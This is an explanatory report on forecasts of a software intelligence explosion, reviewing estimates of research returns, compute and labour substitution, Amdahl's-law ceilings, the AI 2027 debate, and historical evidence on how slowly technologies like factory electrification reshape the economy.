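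Both methods leave out research done elsewhere. For instance, language models use residual connections, an idea that owes much to computer vision, and OpenAI also draws on academic work. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) gives a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It builds on Eth and Davidson's report, and both rely heavily on earlier estimates from Epoch AI. Davidson and Houlden start with the historical growth of human research effort and software, then adjust for the shortage of experiment compute and for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. These adjustments are partly guesswork.

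The published values of r differ in what they estimate. Davidson and Houlden's estimate already accounts for fixed experiment compute, while Ho and Whitfill correct for it afterwards by dividing their estimates by three.

| Source | Measure of research effort | r if experiment compute grows too | r if experiment compute is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Published papers | Above 1 | Below 1 |
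| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and compute at leading companies | 1 | – |
| Davidson and Houlden | Human research effort, with adjustments | – | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |

The last column applies to a company whose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Its estimates range from a third to more than three times what acceleration requires. Historical data do little to narrow this range, because no company has ever increased its research labour enormously while its compute stayed the same.

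Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below, but when r is close to 1 the change is gradual. In Davidson and Houlden's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r−1)) times as long as the last, where p combines λ with the elasticity of research effort to AI labour. If p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, progress is only twice as fast after 20 doublings, by which point software has improved a millionfold. If r is 0.8, progress is 2.8 times slower after the same number of doublings.

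The model also includes a sudden jump in speed when AI takes over the research. Davidson and Houlden think this would make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of eight. After an eightfold jump and those 20 doublings, a company with r at 0.8 would still be progressing almost three times as fast as before the jump. So even if the acceleration doesn't sustain itself, it could still bring several years of progress in one year.

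Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in the same time. In their simulations, acceleration eventually fades as software approaches its limits, which they place between a millionfold and a 10¹⁶-fold improvement from the starting point. They describe the distance to those limits as especially uncertain.

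### Reported and measured uplift

A note for METR identifies the effect of AI capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain part of the feedback loop. Much of the evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them, and people can be badly wrong about this. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They took 19 per cent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

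AI has improved a great deal since then. METR's later study of developers estimated an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought understated the benefit. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported uplifts of 1.4 to 2. Anthropic's staff may report higher uplifts because they have better models and more practice, but they may also overestimate their uplift by more.

Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Counting output avoids relying on opinions, but, as Kwa argued, more code needn't mean proportionally more research. When Anthropic compared AI's research decisions with those of its researchers, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. This suggests that AI's judgement is improving, but it doesn't show how much that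 speeds up research.

In July 2026, METR compared the cost of using AI agents and people to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. From interviews with contributors, METR estimated that human labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The AI agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. If other research is similar, running many more agents would add little. However, the result comes from a single run on one narrow task, and better models might keep finding improvements for longer.

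Companies' budgets provide another estimate of how much research effort rises with capability. If a company divides its spending efficiently, an input's share of the budget equals the elasticity of research effort with respect to that input. Cunningham and colleagues use older data to estimate that one more ECI point is equivalent to having roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. If running AI researchers takes 10 per cent of the research budget, each point raises research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. Reaching the 15 per cent threshold would require spending at least half of the budget on AI researchers. Nobody outside the companies knows the actual share, but it was probably well below half in 2026.

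The trials and the budget calculation both suggest that the 9 per cent figure is too high as an average for 2025 and early 2026. They are less informative about the newest models, which have had the least testing of this kind.

### Revenue that buys more compute

So far the number of chips has been fixed. In practice, better AI earns more money, and companies spend it on larger training runs, more experiments and more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula that adds these effects to the research loop, though they haven't yet estimated this version. If y is the proportional increase in a company's revenue from one more ECI point, compute takes two-thirds of research spending, and extra data is ignored, the condition is roughly:

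0.56 + 6.5y + (0.67 × 6.5y) > 1, so y must be greater than about 0.04

If training compute quadruples and algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the ECI of the best models rises by about 16 points a year. Better models alone would then have to raise revenue by about 90 per cent a year. AI companies' revenue has been roughly tripling each year, so the combined loop could already be strong enough for a single company. But part of that growth comes from customers finding uses for existing models, and investors still provide much of what these companies spend.

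The loop is much weaker across the whole economy. Companies can outbid each other for chips, but together they can't buy more than the factories produce. Executives in a survey of more than 5,000 expected, on average, that AI would raise their firms' output by 0.8 per cent over three years. At that rate, economic growth would add almost nothing to the loop.

The result could change if AI automated work outside AI companies. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that make one another more productive, with rising output paying for more research. When they simulate full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere, growth becomes infinite within six years, which in practice means it would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. They find that bottlenecks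 don't prevent this acceleration if automation advances fast enough. The simulation assumes full automation of software research from the start, so it can't show when the six years would begin.

In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought estimates the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration: about 50 per cent for software improvements alone, 65 per cent for better chip designs and technology, and 80 per cent for producing more chips. These estimates are judgements based on qualitative arguments. The loops more likely to sustain acceleration are also slower, because building a chip factory takes much longer than installing a better algorithm.

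### What laboratories could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and, in most cases, share without giving away technical secrets.

| Data | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | Whether algorithmic efficiency grows threefold or tenfold a year, and so whether r is nearer 1 or 2 |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | How fast research effort is growing, and whether AI's share of it is large enough to meet the threshold |
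| Staff numbers by role and seniority | Whether growth in headcount means growth in research |
| Trials of how much more productive a better model makes researchers | The response of research effort to capability |
| AI's results when it works alone on real training problems | Whether success on benchmarks carries over to research |
| Trials that give teams different amounts of labour and compute | How much fixed experiment compute would hold back AI researchers |
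| Gains in algorithmic efficiency at several model sizes | Whether better algorithms raise capability as much as more compute does |
| Revenue over time, and how financing costs change as models improve | The strength of the loop through investment |

Varying teams' compute at random would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, doubling only the researchers should raise research effort by about 26 per cent. If managers expected much more than that, their answers would be evidence, though only opinion, that AI labour could drive progress without many more chips.

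A company could test the most uncertain term directly by randomly assigning its research teams either its best model or one that scores five ECI points lower, then comparing how much research they complete over several months. If each ECI point raises research output by 9 per cent, as the staff survey implies, teams with the better model should complete about 1.5 times as much as the others. If the effect is just large enough for acceleration to sustain itself, they would complete about 2.2 times as much.

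## Inputs that more AI labour cannot replace

Comparing teams that use better and worse models would show how much AI adds to research now. The benefit may not keep growing, because research also needs things that AI labour doesn't supply: work that only people can currently do, chips to run experiments on, and training runs large enough for new methods to help. Economists call inputs complements when σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is below 1. In that case, adding more of one input can't indefinitely make up for a shortage of the other.

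### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Suppose an hour's journey consists of 54 minutes on a train and six minutes on foot. A train twice as fast would shorten the journey to 33 minutes, making it about 1.8 times as fast. Even a train that arrived instantly would leave the six-minute walk, so a faster train can never make the journey more than ten times as fast.

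If AI does 90 per cent of research work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes ten times as fast. At 99 per cent, it becomes 100 times as fast. Once AI is very quick at most tasks, making it quicker adds little, and nearly all further gains come from automating the remaining tasks.

Amdahl's law assumes that each result still needs the same amount of every kind of work, but researchers can change the mix. If programming takes almost no effort, a team can write more checks and display its results more clearly, which saves some of the time people would have spent interpreting the results.

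### The ceiling on partly automated research

Karthik Tadepalli's paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula that allows for this freedom. If tasks are complements, research capacity can't exceed:

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

L is human labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Two effects determine the ceiling. As in Davidson's takeoff model, people freed from the automated tasks move to the remaining ones, which multiplies the effort on each by 1/(1 − α). Unlimited output from the automated tasks also partly makes up for limited output from the rest, which multiplies research by a further (1 − α)^(−σ/(1 − σ)).

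When 90 per cent of tasks are automated, the first part is 10 for any value of σ. The second part is 1 when σ is 0, 2.7 when σ is 0.3 and 37 when σ is 0.61. The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of what people would produce without AI.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 27 | 366 |
| 99% | 100 | 720 | 134,000 |

The σ = 0 column follows Amdahl's law. Davidson's takeoff model sets σ at two-thirds, which gives a ceiling of 1,000 at 90 per cent automation. There is no ceiling when σ is 1 or more.

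Nobody has estimated σ for research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from Epoch AI's GATE model, and similar models use values between 0.5 and 0.67. These values are based on how readily machines replace workers across the economy, and research may be quite different. The choice between 10 and 366 therefore depends on a number taken from other kinds of work.

Approaching a high ceiling also takes a great deal of AI labour. In Tadepalli's model, with σ at 0.61 and 90 per cent of tasks automated, AI labour equal to 10 times the human workforce makes research 11 times as productive, 100 times the workforce makes it 68 times as productive, and 1,000 times makes it 207 times as productive. Running more AI researchers helps almost in proportion to their number at first, but later automating another task helps more than adding researchers.

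### The argument over *AI 2027*

The forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, imply that people working without AI or additional compute would need more than a century to reach superintelligence. The scenario fits this work into a few years by assuming that AI multiplies the pace of progress by five once it can do all the coding, by 25 once it can replace the best researchers, and eventually by up to 2,000.

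One critic called this a bet against Amdahl's law. Suppose that AI research consists of 200 activities, and AI is superb at 190 of them but no help with the other ten, which make up 1 per cent of the work. Progress can then be at most 100 times as fast. The critic thought some activities, such as judging the quality of writing or business plans, would be hard to automate for a long time. The critic also thought engineers often run into Amdahl's law when they try to make a complex system just twice as fast.

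Defenders replied that the scenario's larger speed-ups come only after AI can do the whole job of the best human researcher. An AI that was only as good as people at the ten hard activities but worked 30 times as fast would raise the limit from 100 to 3,000. The critic admitted misunderstanding the milestones. The disagreement then moved to how long AI would take to progress from coding to the whole job. The scenario mostly allows the equivalent of 1.5 to 10 years of unaided human work for this, but the critic expected it to take longer.

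One of the scenario's authors also argued that AI can speed up progress without shortening the slow steps, by choosing much better experiments so that researchers learn more from each one. The critic answered that few activities multiply the value of all the others, and that AI would probably learn to choose experiments well only after it had learned to run them. This reply is a reason to expect modest speed-ups before full automation, but it doesn't limit speed-ups afterwards.

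Another defender compared AI research with pure mathematics, where a billion copies of the best mathematicians, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, would surely speed up progress more than a thousandfold. Any limit that remains after AI can do every task must therefore come from something other than labour, and in AI research the obvious candidate is compute for experiments.

The same defender guessed that the best employees use compute about ten times as well as the median employee, and that AI might surpass the best by twice that gap on a log scale, or 100-fold. The same reasoning gives only a 14-fold improvement if it starts from the 3.7-fold gap between top and median researchers in the AI Futures Model.

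### AI labour and experiment compute

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest objections to self-sustaining acceleration. The objection depends on a different σ, the one between research labour and experiment compute.

If that σ is above 1, AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating progress as long as r, the returns to research, is above 1. If σ is exactly 1 and compute has two-thirds of the weight, r has to be above 3. If σ is below 1, the acceleration eventually fades whatever r is, unless improvements become easier to find as algorithms get better.

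A temporary speed-up could still be large. If compute accounts for two-thirds of a laboratory's research budget and σ is 0.5, unlimited labour would raise research effort by only 50 per cent. Research effort would rise fivefold if σ were 0.8, and 38-fold if it were 0.9. The limit also depends on which input is scarce today. If σ is 0.5 but compute is only a third of the budget, unlimited labour would triple research effort. A laboratory with many chips and few researchers therefore has much more to gain from AI labour than one whose researchers are already waiting for chips.

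Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 annual observations between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, compute and the rental price of chips. Their basic equation is:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/c)

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and c is the price of compute. If the price of compute halves relative to wages and companies respond by using twice as much per employee, σ is 1. If they keep the same amount per employee, σ is 0. The equation assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research they want to do.

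This gave a σ of 2.58, so compute and labour appeared to be strong substitutes. But as AI models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured compute by the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the company's largest models, which gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which labour and experiments are perfect complements.

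The same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages stay constant, the price of compute halves, the largest models take eight times as much compute to train, and the company starts spending a larger share of its research budget on compute. An experiment at a tenth of the largest model's size now costs four times as much. If the relevant input is raw compute, the company is spending a larger share on something that has become cheaper, so compute must be a good substitute for staff. If it is near-full-size experiments, the input has become more expensive and the company is still spending more on it, presumably because staff can't replace it.

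Better data would make it easier to choose between the two measures. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the estimate, but doing so changes it completely, which counts against the higher estimate. The lower estimate has a more basic problem because they had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-full-size experiments the same in every company and year, so they warn that the lower estimate could be badly wrong.

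Even the ratio for 2024 is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went into experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10 per cent went into final training runs.

The higher estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, and 0.89 is too close to 1 to tell whether the inputs were substitutes or complements. Companies may also have bought more compute mainly because larger models worked better, regardless of its price. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. A forecaster who picked either estimate would mostly be choosing an assumption about how large experiments need to be.

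Researchers can reduce the need for large experiments by extrapolating from small ones. If tests a thousandth of the size are just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a one-off gain of this kind doesn't change whether progress can keep accelerating, but AI that kept getting better at extrapolating would, because the effective number of experiments would grow without new chips.

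### Improvements that need larger training runs

Algorithmic progress is easiest to extrapolate if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the study behind the estimate that efficiency triples every year, left out changes in how strongly models improve with scale because its data suggested that these changes had a negligible effect. Later experiments found that the gains from the largest algorithmic improvements depended on scale.

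*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared how much compute it took to train small language models to the same performance with and without various improvements. Most individual improvements saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped, so the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

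The big exception was the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, which replaced the older LSTM after 2017. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated that switching to even an early transformer improved efficiency 352-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more for large models, improved it by another factor of 3.7.

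Efficiency rose about 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, or nearly 12 doublings. Improvements that work equally well at any scale contributed only a factor of 2.6, or fewer than one and a half of those doublings.

Measured efficiency can grow without any new invention if training runs get larger. Suppose a company trains a larger model every year using the same kind of transformer. Its efficiency appears to rise by about 63 per cent a year compared with an LSTM, but not at all compared with another transformer. If forecasters credit such gains to research, their estimates of r will be too high for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because that part of the growth would stop when its training runs stopped growing.

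Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with the formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute, in suitable units. Better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. After that, they don't help until the company can do a larger training run. It could put more of its existing chips into one run or train for longer, but both options have limits.

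A shortage of compute could also prevent researchers from finding these improvements. If a method works slightly worse than the existing one on small models but much better on large ones, a laboratory that tests ideas only on small models will discard it. AI systems doing this research would have the same problem unless they could predict from theory which methods would improve with scale.

The evidence for scale-dependence comes mostly from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, whereas the largest models of 2023 had many billions. Gundlach and colleagues say their results depend on how well they tuned the older designs, since a better-tuned LSTM might have fallen behind more slowly. They also didn't test improvements in training data, and they stopped at 2023, before reinforcement learning and reasoning models became important. They cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models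 was worth about a tenfold increase in training compute. Almost all the scale-dependent progress came from two changes, so it is a poor guide to whether the next big improvement will need larger training runs.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli's model combines the ceiling on partly automated research with growth in the amount of AI labour. He defines AI's capability as the share of research tasks it can do, and its efficiency as the amount of research it does on those tasks per unit of compute. If the numbers of people and chips are fixed, progress keeps accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

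If only efficiency improves, AI does more work on the same tasks, and the pace of research approaches a limit set by the people doing the remaining tasks. If only capability improves, that limit rises, but the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Neither can make up for the other, so in the long run, whether progress accelerates depends on whichever improves more slowly.

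He measures each by its returns to research. For this kind of efficiency, the returns are its value of r. For capability, they are the number of times the ceiling doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if both numbers exceed 1.

Estimating efficiency returns takes only two growth rates. In natural logarithms, his central figures are 0.92 a year for efficiency and 0.86 a year for research effort, which he measures by staff numbers. The result is:

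efficiency returns = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Capability is harder to measure, because nobody has published a complete list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon, and then estimates how much of the work lies in longer tasks. From tasks that METR has timed people doing, he infers that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. He attributes 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons to better software and the rest to more compute, which a company with fixed chips wouldn't have. His formula is:

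capability returns = (k × s × h) / [(1 − σ) × g]

Here k is 1.31 and describes how quickly work thins out in longer tasks, and s is the 46 per cent due to software. The growth rate of the time horizon, h, is 1.93, and g is again the growth rate of research effort. With σ at 0.61, the formula gives 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the ceiling about 11-fold.

The figure of 3.45 is well above 1, but it depends on k, which Tadepalli fitted to only 15 tasks, all longer than four hours. Fitting k to tasks longer than one hour would lower it to 0.52 and capability returns to about 1.4. Setting only σ to zero would reduce returns to 1.3, and making both changes would reduce them to 0.5, too low for acceleration. METR's tasks are also tidier than most research, so they may be a poor guide to the parts that are hardest to automate.

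To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the six inputs. Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of them. In 37 per cent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't, and in 7 per cent the reverse happened. The 49 per cent depends on the input ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence, and he says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

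He thinks a more robust result is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because its returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations. His main conclusion is that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important uncertainty. Knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration occurs in the model, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

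The four estimates that he combined to get 0.92 show why this input matters so much.

| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year (natural log) | Weight | Efficiency returns if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling cost of running open models at a fixed test score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train image-recognition models | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
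| Only the language-model improvements that work at any scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The last row uses the work of Gundlach and colleagues. If the improvements it counts are the only ones that would continue on a fixed stock of chips, efficiency returns are far too low for acceleration. But the row measures the cost of training models, whereas Tadepalli's model depends on the cost of running them. The first row measures running costs, though only over about 19 months, and developers can also lower those costs by using more compute in training.

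In the ranking, σ accounts for just 2 per cent of the uncertainty. Complementarity may still matter, because every simulation assumed that research tasks were complements, with σ between 0 and 0.83, and capability returns usually stayed above 1 across that range. More importantly, this σ concerns tasks done by people and by AI. The model omits the σ that Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate, which is between labour and experiment compute.

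Tadepalli acknowledges that experiment compute, which his model leaves out, is one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. Counting it as part of past research effort would raise the growth in effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lower efficiency returns to 0.8. His model also leaves out growth in training compute. Both omissions make acceleration on fixed chips look easier than it may be.

Another omission has the opposite effect. The model treats AI that chooses research directions far better than any person as only more efficient at that task, so it can't produce an acceleration driven by superhuman research taste, which is central to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. It also never reaches full automation, because people always keep some share of the tasks. The model is therefore more useful for judging the years before AI can do all research than for predicting what would follow.

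### Experiments that would measure σ

A laboratory could estimate the σ between labour and experiment compute by randomly assigning teams to four groups: usual resources, more labour, more compute, or more of both. Past data can't separate the effects of labour and compute well, because successful companies increased both together.

The increases would have to be large. The table shows how much research effort should rise when labour increases and compute stays fixed, if compute starts at two-thirds of the budget.

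| Increase in labour | σ near 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | None | 1.2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 10-fold | None | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 100-fold | None | 1.5-fold | 4.6-fold | 20-fold |

Doubling a team's labour would barely distinguish a σ of 0.5 from one of 2.58, because the difference in results would be smaller than the usual variation between teams. Asking managers what they could achieve with twice the researchers would be cheaper but has the same problem. Asking about 100 times the researchers would separate the two cases better, but managers have no experience of that.

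A laboratory could not give a team 100 times as many human researchers, but it could give the team many more AI agents. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in the experiment because it is cheaper. Using AI labour is also closer to the situation forecasters want to predict. But the agents would have to be good enough to work as researchers. If they could only write code, the gains from adding more of them would be limited because the research would be only partly automated, and the laboratory might wrongly blame a shortage of compute.

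A short trial would also make σ look too low, because a team that suddenly has plenty of labour and few chips may take months to develop theories and small tests that replace large experiments. The results would be hard to judge as well, since one team may use another's ideas and a few lucky discoveries can outweigh everything else.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Combining the two would show which of Whitfill and Wu's measures of compute is right. The laboratory could apply each team's best discovery to models of several sizes. If teams with few chips found improvements that worked just as well on the largest models, raw compute would be the better measure and AI labour could replace much of it. If their improvements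 shrank or disappeared on the largest models while those from teams with many chips did not, researchers would need near-full-size experiments.

Only a few companies could run the largest of these tests, because each one takes as much compute as training a leading model. Smaller laboratories could still test models across several orders of magnitude and see whether the benefit of each discovery grew, stayed constant or shrank. Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials to estimate σ.

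## From capable AI to changes in the economy

Even if AI research accelerates and no chip shortage stops it, the economy may change much more slowly. Suppose AI goes from hopeless to expert at bookkeeping in one year, but businesses replace their accounting systems every eight years. About an eighth of them will switch each year, so the full effect on bookkeeping will take about eight years. It would come faster if AI gave businesses a reason to scrap systems that still work, or made replacing them much easier. Much of the disagreement about impact takeoff is over whether more capable AI would do either.

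### Four stages between a method and its effects

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. Their "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. In their view, AI will have to pass through the same stages as those technologies did, and each stage has its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

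| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: researchers make AI more capable | Large language models | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
| Products: developers build something useful with the methods | An AI code editor | Reliability, safety testing, and know-how that organisations have never written down |
| Adoption: people and firms start using the products | Individuals creating simple apps | The time people need to change their habits |
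| Reorganisation: firms, laws and customs change to suit the technology | Extreme personalisation | Investment, and agreement among many people |

Self-driving cars show how slow the product stage can be. The program AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and other games within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This process took over two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone, so developers could expand the driving only a little each round.

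Good test results can also hide a product's faults. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis. *Position*, a 2026 conference paper on clinical AI, argues that this problem is common. Many systems that were accurate on past records failed in practice, while some with modest benchmark scores helped patients.

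People's habits can slow the adoption of a product that works. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor report that nearly a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Usage rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This example supports both sides, since most people did not use a better tool that was available to them, but a change to the product then solved much of the problem at once.

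If the stages mostly follow one another, their durations add up. If reorganisation takes 20 years, cutting the time to invent a method from five years to one makes little difference to the total. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

### Factory electrification

Their main historical example is the electric motor. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain why the benefits took so long to arrive.

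A steam-powered factory had a large engine that turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. At first, owners often added electric motors that each turned a shaft for a group of machines, and kept the rest of the factory as it was. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings with the machines arranged in the order of the work. One section could also stop for changes while the others kept running. But most owners couldn't justify replacing a factory that still worked, so they waited until they needed a new one. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

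Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, grew by more than 5 per cent a year, up from less than 1 per cent a year over the previous three decades. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the acceleration.

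Adoption grew much more steadily than productivity. Based on figures for 1899, 1919 and 1929, the ratio of electric to other power in factories grew by about 15 per cent a year both before and after 1919. Yet productivity in 1915 showed little sign of the later gains. Electrification is therefore better evidence that a technology's effects can arrive late than that they arrive gradually.

David and Wright attribute the surge to the end of mass immigration from Europe as well as to electricity. Once it ended, industrial wages rose by 50 to 70 per cent relative to prices, and employers reorganised work to use labour better. The surge was small compared with AI forecasts. Productivity in the whole private economy grew by about 2 per cent a year in the 1920s, whereas transformative AI as Cotra defines it would make the economy grow by about 30 per cent a year.

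### Whether capable AI removes its own barriers

Unlike an electric motor, AI might be able to redesign the factory around it. People who expect a fast impact takeoff argue that a company wouldn't have to reorganise before using sufficiently capable AI, because the AI could learn unwritten rules by asking colleagues, as a new employee does. It could also write the software needed to connect it to old systems. If established companies were still slow to use AI, new ones built around it could take their customers.

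Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that technologies spread slowly but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimate how much superintelligent AI would change things.

Software should be the easiest case for the fast view. Developers can test a program in minutes, undo most mistakes and distribute a new version worldwide at almost no cost. AI could write the program, check it, move a customer's data and train the customer's staff. The remaining limits would be customers' trust and attention. Better AI could increase trust by failing less often. Attention is harder to expand, because people would have no more hours to use apps even if there were a thousand times as many.

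Clinical trials are a harder case. Suppose a new drug takes three years to design and seven to test. AI that designed drugs instantly would cut the total only from ten years to seven. A trial of whether patients live five years longer has to run for five years, unless regulators accept an earlier sign such as a shrinking tumour. Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies probably won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers run many more experiments on people.

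AI could still greatly increase the number of new drugs. If better design raised the share of drugs that succeed in trials from one in ten to three in ten, the same trials would produce three times as many successful drugs. The length of a trial only delays each drug, while the number of patients and clinics limits how many drugs companies can test. AI can make that limit matter less by choosing better candidates, so medicine could improve much faster after an initial wait of several years.

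In construction, AI could speed up design, scheduling and permit applications. But concrete still takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, and people or machines still have to lay the bricks. If design and administration make up a fifth of a building's cost, making them free lowers that cost by no more than a fifth. Larger savings would need robots, which factories would first have to produce in large numbers. The fast view may eventually prove right about construction too, but the change can come only as fast as people or machines can build the robots.

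Very persuasive AI might talk managers and officials out of their caution. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for charity. This doesn't refute the prediction, because people often donate willingly. An official persuaded by AI would still need trial results to know whether a drug was safe.

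Slow adoption could also slow the growth of capability. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers need feedback from real use to make further progress. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. Slow adoption would also leave AI companies with less revenue to spend on chips. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even minor obstacles to deployment will slow progress if it still requires more compute.

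### Narrow and broad capabilities

If AI gets much better at improving algorithms but hardly better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract, AI research could accelerate while the economy barely changes, even with no barriers to adoption. Cunningham and colleagues model this by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. In their model, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research.

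If S is the combined strength of the feedback loops, which must exceed 1 for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate by itself, broad capabilities accelerate only if:

S + change in pass-through > 1

The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If S is 1.2 and the pass-through is constant, efficiency and broad capabilities both accelerate. If the pass-through falls by 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the sum of S and this change is 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then makes efficiency grow about 15 per cent faster, but broad capabilities grow about 7 per cent more slowly.

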